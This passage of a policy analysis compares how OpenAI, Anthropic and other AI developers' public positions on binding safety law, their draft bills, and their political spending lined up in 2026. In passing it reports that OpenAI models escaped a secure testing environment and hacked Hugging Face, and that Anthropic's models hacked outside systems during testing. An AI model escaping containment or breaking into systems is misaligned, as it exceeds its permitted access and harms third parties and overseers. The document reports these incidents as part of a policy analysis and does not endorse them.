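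CAISI would also have a deadline. The Institute for Security + Technology, which published Khan's analysis, points out that if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency could miss the deadline for every major release, and developers would still have complied with the law. The blueprint did keep liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, which is consistent with OpenAI's testimony in May against the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444.

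OpenAI's support for another Illinois bill, SB 315, is better evidence than the blueprint because legislators had already written the bill's duties, including yearly outside audits. OpenAI cited the bill as a model in early June, a month before Governor Pritzker signed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. SB 315 still went further than SB 53 by requiring audits.

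On 21 August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company wanted the law to make developers monitor their models during training and evaluation for signs of hacking or access to confidential data, and maintain stronger security throughout development.

The request closely matched what had gone wrong at OpenAI in July, when its models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. A break-in that injures nobody doesn't count as a loss of control under SB 53's reporting rules. In September, Lehane described a duty that would fill part of this gap. A developer would have to notify another organisation promptly in writing if its model got past that organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, changed or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

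OpenAI had already expanded its own monitoring, so it was partly asking the state to require what it now did. The duty would still have been a burden. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On 9 September Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting before it adjourned. He also wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, which went beyond the June blueprint's recommendations from CAISI. He didn't say who could order a developer to stop. He expected OpenAI to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" but didn't name a federal bill, although the FRONTIER Act had been before the House since July.

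In the same post, Lehane endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before. Three of the four put few duties on OpenAI itself:

- AB 1405 regulates AI auditors.
- AB 1864 requires gene-synthesis companies and makers of synthesis equipment to follow federal screening standards.
- SB 813 creates a process for recognising auditors, whom developers do not have to hire.

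Of the four bills OpenAI endorsed, only SB 1119, on children's chatbots, mainly binds companies like OpenAI. All four had already passed the legislature, and Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that same day. OpenAI had backed SB 1119 in August, but it endorsed the other three too late to affect their text, and they place little burden on it.

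### Anthropic's June framework

In February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it suggested that national regulation might be the best way to apply its safety recommendations to the whole industry. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) set out what that regulation should contain in its Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposal, said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

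The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research and development budget of over $1 billion. It would therefore cover a laboratory with no sales that spent $2 billion a year on research, whereas SB 53 would exempt that laboratory from most duties.

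Anthropic limited these duties to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three risks. Developers would publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a system card when they released a substantially more capable model. They would certify each year that they had followed their framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

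Every covered developer would have to start working regularly with an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk reports and most capable models, then publish a review of the developer's claims. To keep companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases.

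Anthropic changed its position most on enforcement. In 2024 it had resisted enforcement before harm occurred. Its 2026 framework describes how an agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

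The timing roughly fits Dario Amodei's August 2024 estimate that detailed rules might become appropriate in two to three years. Anthropic presented the blocking powers as options for lawmakers. It said they could start with a lighter approach, such as requiring the agency to go to court instead of acting directly, or preventing it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk.

Anthropic was more definite about state laws. It wrote that Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only on the subjects that law covered. It added that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) noted that President Trump was then urging Congress to supersede state rules.

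### The draft bill reported in October

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the bill's binding duties to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models.

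The draft was less demanding than the framework in several important respects:

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Government standards, possibly licences | Registration with the Commerce Department; evaluators certify themselves |
| Evaluators' pay | Government or pooled funding suggested | Developers may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
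| Urgent findings | No special deadline for evaluators | Report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Who can block it | An agency directly or through a court, depending on the option | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
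| State laws | Overridden only by an equally strong federal law | Overrides laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The requirement that it be imminent could be hard to meet. If evaluators found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the danger would be foreseeable, but a judge might not consider it imminent without evidence that someone planned to use the model this way. Under the June framework's broadest option, the evaluators' finding of a significant risk could have been enough.

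Hashim (2026) criticises the draft's court procedure in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would have to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

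The draft would also have barred every other federal agency and official from suspending a model, and Hashim reports that it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one on the grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it would probably make blocking a model harder than under existing law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would require licensed assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend a model without first going to court. Bullock also warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic itself had warned about such evaluator shopping in June.

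A company can have good reasons to want a judge involved. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls kept two of Anthropic's models offline from 12 June to 1 July. In November, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that shutting down a model should require a clear threshold and a judge's approval, with faster review for urgent cases. Without these safeguards, it said, officials could shut down models because they disliked a company or what its models produced.

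The export controls came two days after Anthropic published its framework, which already included court enforcement as one option. The controls may help explain why the October draft made a court order the only route. But a bill could require a court order without such a narrow test, by letting the judge block a model that posed a significant catastrophic risk before the danger became imminent.

### Did Anthropic abandon its position on state laws?

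Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that overriding state laws contradicted Anthropic's June position that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions can be compatible, because Anthropic had always accepted preemption in exchange for a strong enough federal law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft also left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

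But the draft was weaker than what Anthropic had asked for in June, which was a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft's rules on evaluators and on blocking models were weaker than the framework's. It also didn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Because the draft would have overridden state frontier safety laws, only Congress could have tightened the rules. In 2025, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic had wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

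Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked to see the framework as a bill. He said the company had shared the text with only a few congressional offices and that the text didn't include everything Anthropic wanted (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz objected that even an incomplete draft can become the starting point for negotiations, and he took this one as a sign that Anthropic would accept a weak compromise.

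Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said Anthropic would reconsider the risk thresholds and propose requirements for evaluators, including protections against evaluator shopping, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Anthropic had not produced a final text when the report appeared on 22 October. The revisions will show whether the company wants federal law to be as strong as its own framework or was content with less.

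### Why the two companies asked when they did

Both companies gave new capabilities as their main reason. Anthropic cited Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. OpenAI cited its new Astra model and evidence that AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days.

These developments in capabilities don't by themselves explain why OpenAI and Anthropic asked for mandatory rules. They fit the dates of the proposals, and the two companies have good reason to want rules if they believe their own warnings. But Google, Meta and xAI were also developing powerful models, and there is no record of their making similar requests to Congress.

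The Hugging Face attack happened in July, so it can't explain the June proposals, but it helps explain OpenAI's August request, which focused on monitoring models during development. It may also explain why Lehane wrote more urgently in September than OpenAI had in June. By then Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models hacked outside systems during testing. Reuters also reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. After such incidents, supporting regulation could help reassure investors as well as lawmakers.

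A less favourable explanation is that the companies wanted to raise their rivals' costs. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI proposed could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers if the rules eventually applied to more companies. If compliance cost every developer $25 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.05% for one with revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI itself warned California in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage companies often could not.

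A serious problem with this explanation is that the companies asked lawmakers to exempt most small competitors. Lehane wanted federal rules to apply to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and not to start-ups, and Anthropic's framework set high revenue and spending thresholds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, nevertheless complained that the October draft's lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. If the final bill kept the framework's financial thresholds, the burden would fall mostly on large companies and fast-growing ones about to cross them. Kimura himself thought the extra protections might be necessary even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.

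The companies may also have expected a law and wanted to shape it. Both published their proposals in June, as two House members released their draft of the Great American AI Act. In September, Semafor reported that AI laboratories were giving congressional staff feedback on an unpublished Senate bill. A company that expected a law could ask for mandatory rules and still try to make them less strict.

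But a federal law was far from certain. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) pointed out in April that Congress had repeatedly got stuck on technology policy. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. So a company may have asked for federal rules partly because it doubted it would have to follow them soon. That wasn't the whole reason, because OpenAI and Anthropic also supported SB 315, a state law that will require them to undergo audits.

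No single motive explains everything the two companies did. New capabilities and the prospect of legislation best fit the June proposals, and the July incidents best fit OpenAI's request for monitoring. Both companies also wanted limits on government power. OpenAI accepted compulsory testing but opposed letting CAISI block a release, and Anthropic's draft required a court to find an imminent catastrophe. These limits are consistent with the graded version of the voluntary-versus-binding explanation, in which developers resist rules more as the rules give the government more control.

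### The White House Accord and the other developers

On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Less than three weeks earlier, Lehane had written that voluntary commitments were not enough. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). NDTV Profit reported that the accord is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" (*‘Robust Internal Control’*, 2026).

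A company can sign a voluntary agreement while asking for a law, and Lehane had already proposed that industry standards complement mandatory rules. But the accord is much weaker than what OpenAI and Anthropic had requested. A developer that refuses to hire an auditor under the accord breaks a promise to the president, whereas one that refuses the audit required by Illinois's SB 315 can face a penalty of up to $3 million.

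| Developer | Position on binding rules for catastrophic risk in 2026 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed SB 315; asked Congress for mandatory rules | Signed |
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 315; drafted a federal bill | Signed |
| Google | At odds with Anthropic over a Massachusetts bill | Signed |
| Meta | No recorded position | Signed |
| xAI | No recorded position on a particular bill | Signed |
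| Microsoft | No recorded position | Not among the six signatories |

The Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies about the proposal. Anthropic probably supported it, since its framework asked for regular independent evaluation. If Google opposed the requirement, it would have accepted an outside auditor voluntarily but resisted a similar legal duty, as the voluntary-versus-binding explanation predicts.

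OpenAI's position is harder to classify. Lehane wrote in September that the company supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. It may have objected to the four-month schedule, compared with yearly audits in Illinois, or to another part of the proposal. Its support for audits doesn't mean it would accept every audit requirement.

There is less evidence about Meta and Microsoft. Trade groups were more active, but their positions don't show what an individual member wants. In May the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad state AI law, saying it risked creating a "fragmented regulatory environment". Broadband Breakfast reported that he signed it anyway.

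xAI's conduct differed between catastrophic risk and present harm. In September its leader joined those of OpenAI and Anthropic in calling for slower development of frontier AI, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. But in April xAI had sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination. Jung writes that the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement two weeks later, on the day the Justice Department joined the case, and that the court blocked enforcement three days after that.

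This resembles xAI's choice in Europe, where it signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and rejected the copyright chapter. xAI's record fits the harm-type explanation better than any other large developer's. Still, calling for a slower pace is easier for a company than accepting a law that enforces one, and xAI has not backed a specific federal bill that would enforce a slower pace.

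## Do lobbying and election spending match the stated positions?

A public endorsement is imperfect evidence of what a company wants. A company risks little by endorsing a bill that is sure to pass, and OpenAI listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws it supports only after the bill had become law. A company also risks little by taking a position on a bill that is likely to fail, such as the Illinois liability shield that Anthropic criticised. It can also stay silent while its trade group fights a bill.

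Political spending is a useful check on stated positions because it costs the giver money. But a donor may back a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. A gift from a company's own funds is better evidence of the company's position than a personal gift from an executive.

Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but they can take money from 501(c)(4) non-profits, which do not have to name their own.

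### Leading the Future and OpenAI's president

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. In a press release that December, it said it supported candidates who would advance a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025). Its affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, opposes state AI rules. It urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 framework, which would override state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

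Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's committees raised. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal campaign filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025.

Press reports often give higher totals because the network also announced money that donors had only promised. The network started with $140 million in commitments, but NOTUS reported that the main committee's filing for 2025 showed $50.3 million raised.

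The tracker's list of leading donors includes no gift from OpenAI itself. OpenAI says the Brockmans' gifts are personal and do not represent its position. Trackers can obscure the difference between company and personal gifts because they often group personal gifts under the donor's employer, as Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains.

The gifts are still relevant to OpenAI's position. The company's global policy chief helped conceive the network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Brockman has also tied his political giving to OpenAI's mission, in a Wired interview relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Neither connection shows that the company directed the gifts.

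Brockman later dropped plans to give the network another $25 million. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he told OpenAI staff that it "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. He did not say that he disagreed with the network's aims.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It began opposing him in November 2025, when he was far from leading the Democratic primary (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Think Big, the network's committee for Democratic races, eventually spent $8.2 million against him, or 22% of the $37.3 million the tracker counts in spending for or against candidates.

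The advertisements pointed out that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. One asked whether Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". They were not mainly about the act's duties. A rival network, Public First, ran advertisements praising him for writing the act.

The RAISE Act is a binding disclosure law on catastrophic risk, so the harm-type explanation doesn't account for the attack on its sponsor. A preference for federal over state law doesn't fully explain it either, because Bores wanted a seat in Congress, where he would have worked on federal law. The donors may have wanted to prevent a strict federal law, or to discourage other state legislators from writing similar bills. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which is critical of large technology companies, accused the network of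 trying to intimidate lawmakers in the second way, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Bores lost the primary in June 2026, although his supporters outspent his opponents. Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.03 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Another committee, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million. Dream NYC's two largest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, so people at OpenAI funded both sides of the race.

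### Meta's committees

Meta used company money to give $45 million to a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to one for California, according to *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026), which relays a Politico report. Brian Rice, a Meta vice-president, leads the California committee. The American Technology Excellence Project was partly meant to counter state regulation of AI, CNN reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

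Meta then set up two more committees, one for each party. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reported that the company planned to support Republicans in Texas, where it is building three data centres, and candidates in at least four races for the Illinois legislature.

The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* cites a New York Times report that the committees refunded $25 million to Meta in July and August 2026, leaving $40 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments", which isn't enough to tell whether Meta had changed its view of regulation or only of the elections.

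Meta was silent on SB 53, but it put $65 million into state politics around the time Governor Newsom signed the bill, so it probably was not indifferent to state rules. The spending does not show which rules Meta disliked most, because the company also has interests in data centres and social media laws.

CalMatters calculated in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups spending on California's legislative races. Because that figure combines donors, it doesn't show what Google in particular wanted from the legislature.

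### Anthropic and Public First

Anthropic also donated company money, giving $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election.

News reports often left out this restriction. In February, Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the first gift as support for a group backing congressional candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Anthropic had supplied half of Public First Action's $80 million. But according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group announced that total at the end of June, when Anthropic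 had given only $20 million. If the July gift came on top of the $80 million, Anthropic's share was about 40%.

The restriction matters less if Anthropic's money frees other money for elections. Suppose the non-profit had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on education. If Anthropic paid for that work instead, the non-profit could spend the other donors' money on campaigns, unless those donors had also restricted its use.

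Public First Action, a non-profit, sent money to its three affiliated super PACs. By the end of September its Democratic committee had raised $20.74 million, including $15.4 million from Public First Action, according to Transformer's tracker. Most of the original donors of that money remain unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the network for hiding donors while asking AI companies for transparency. It also noted that Leading the Future disclosed all the donors to its super PACs.

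Personal gifts from Anthropic's staff are easier to trace. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First, and five other employees gave about $2.15 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Transformer reports that a Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000. An employee's gift does not necessarily reflect the employer's policy. That includes Brockman's, although his views as OpenAI's president are more likely to affect the company's policy.

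The network mostly supported Anthropic's public positions. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that it backed Bores and sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. It also supported Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law on discrimination. In Tennessee, Public First Action announced advertisements about Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety. The network therefore backed politicians who wanted rules on present harms as well as catastrophic risks, though we cannot infer Anthropic's position on each law from the network's choices.

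Anthropic's draft federal bill in October is harder to reconcile with this campaign. The draft would have overridden the RAISE Act's main duties, and it came only months after a network that Anthropic helped fund had spent $15 million supporting the act's sponsor. But Anthropic had never ruled out preempting state law.

### How the candidates fared

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, said that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won, including Wiener and Rutinel. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First said it had spent more than $63 million.

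These win rates are weak evidence of how voters judged AI regulation. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. Many of both networks' advertisements did not mention AI. Several of Leading the Future's riskier choices lost, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, on whom the network spent $5.2 million.

A winning candidate may also disagree with the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails. A network can still gain from such spending if lawmakers will hear its case, since blocking a bill is easier than passing one.

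### Lobbying reports and trade-group letters

Federal lobbying reports give a company's total spending and the bills or issues it lobbied on. Companies do not have to state whether they supported a bill or how much they spent on each one. A report that named SB 1119's federal equivalent, for example, could come from a company trying to pass it, weaken it or stop it.

Press accounts give some indication of what the lobbying was for. CalMatters reported that Meta spent record sums on lobbying in 2025, while technology interests tried to soften AI rules and shape half a dozen data-centre bills. Birnbaum wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied aggressively against state AI safety rules. This is consistent with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and its attempt to get around SB 53. By the summer, however, OpenAI was endorsing state laws that included audits, so the February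 description does not apply to the whole year.

We can test how well trade groups represent developers by looking at bills on which companies also spoke for themselves:

| Bill | Trade groups | Developers in their own names |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Opposed, or opposed unless amended | Anthropic endorsed; Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI registered no position |
| Illinois SB 315 | TechNet objected to the audits | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed |
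| SB 1119 | Opposed the June version unless amended | OpenAI endorsed the final version |

In each case, the trade groups were more hostile than the developers that took a public position. The comparison is imperfect for SB 1119, because legislators changed the bill between the groups' letters and OpenAI's endorsement. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which included the audits that TechNet disliked. A trade group's opposition is therefore not reliable evidence of either company's views.

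Trade-group lobbying may be a better guide to the positions of companies that said nothing. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which were silent on SB 53, could benefit from the groups' efforts to weaken the bill without attaching their own names. They could also have disagreed with the groups' letters and decided that a public dispute was not worth the trouble. Minutes or records of internal votes could settle the matter by showing what each member asked for, but trade groups seldom publish them.

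### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers' safety practices. These grades can show whether a company's conduct matches its safety promises, but they are a poor guide to its positions on bills, because a company can have good internal practices and still oppose a law that would require them.

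Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial public comments that businesses and others sent to federal agencies about 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against 107 comments they had annotated by hand.

Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through public comments alone. But the researchers recorded what evidence people cited, not whether they wanted a rule, so the results cannot show which developers favoured regulation. The study also leaves out private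 meetings and state legislatures, where developers did much of their lobbying.

### Which developers' spending matches their statements?

| Developer | Company money | Personal money from executives or staff | Match with stated positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million to Public First Action, not for elections | About $3.15 million to the Public First super PAC | Mostly agrees |
| OpenAI | No recorded gift to either network | $25 million from the Brockmans to Leading the Future | Personal gifts conflict with the company's 2026 endorsements |
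| Meta | $65 million, of which $25 million was refunded | No large gift recorded | Agrees with its opposition to SB 1047 |
| Google | Large donor in California | $250,000 from one DeepMind employee to Public First | Too few stated positions to compare |
| xAI | No recorded gift | Over $445 million from Elon Musk across the election | Unclear |
| Microsoft | No recorded gift | No large gift recorded | Unclear |

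Musk spent far more than either AI network, but his spending is weak evidence about AI policy. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas. Musk also has many political and business interests besides xAI. The Brockmans separately gave $25 million to President Trump's super PAC, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. Trump opposed state AI laws, but a donor could support him for many other reasons, so this gift is hard to interpret too.

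The conflict at OpenAI is partly due to timing. Brockman gave to Leading the Future in September 2025, a month after OpenAI had sought a way around SB 53, so the gift matched the company's position then. OpenAI changed its position in 2026, but Leading the Future kept spending the money against the sponsor of a law that the company now says it supports. The network plans to spend again in the 2028 campaign, and a new gift from Brockman would be much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's present position.
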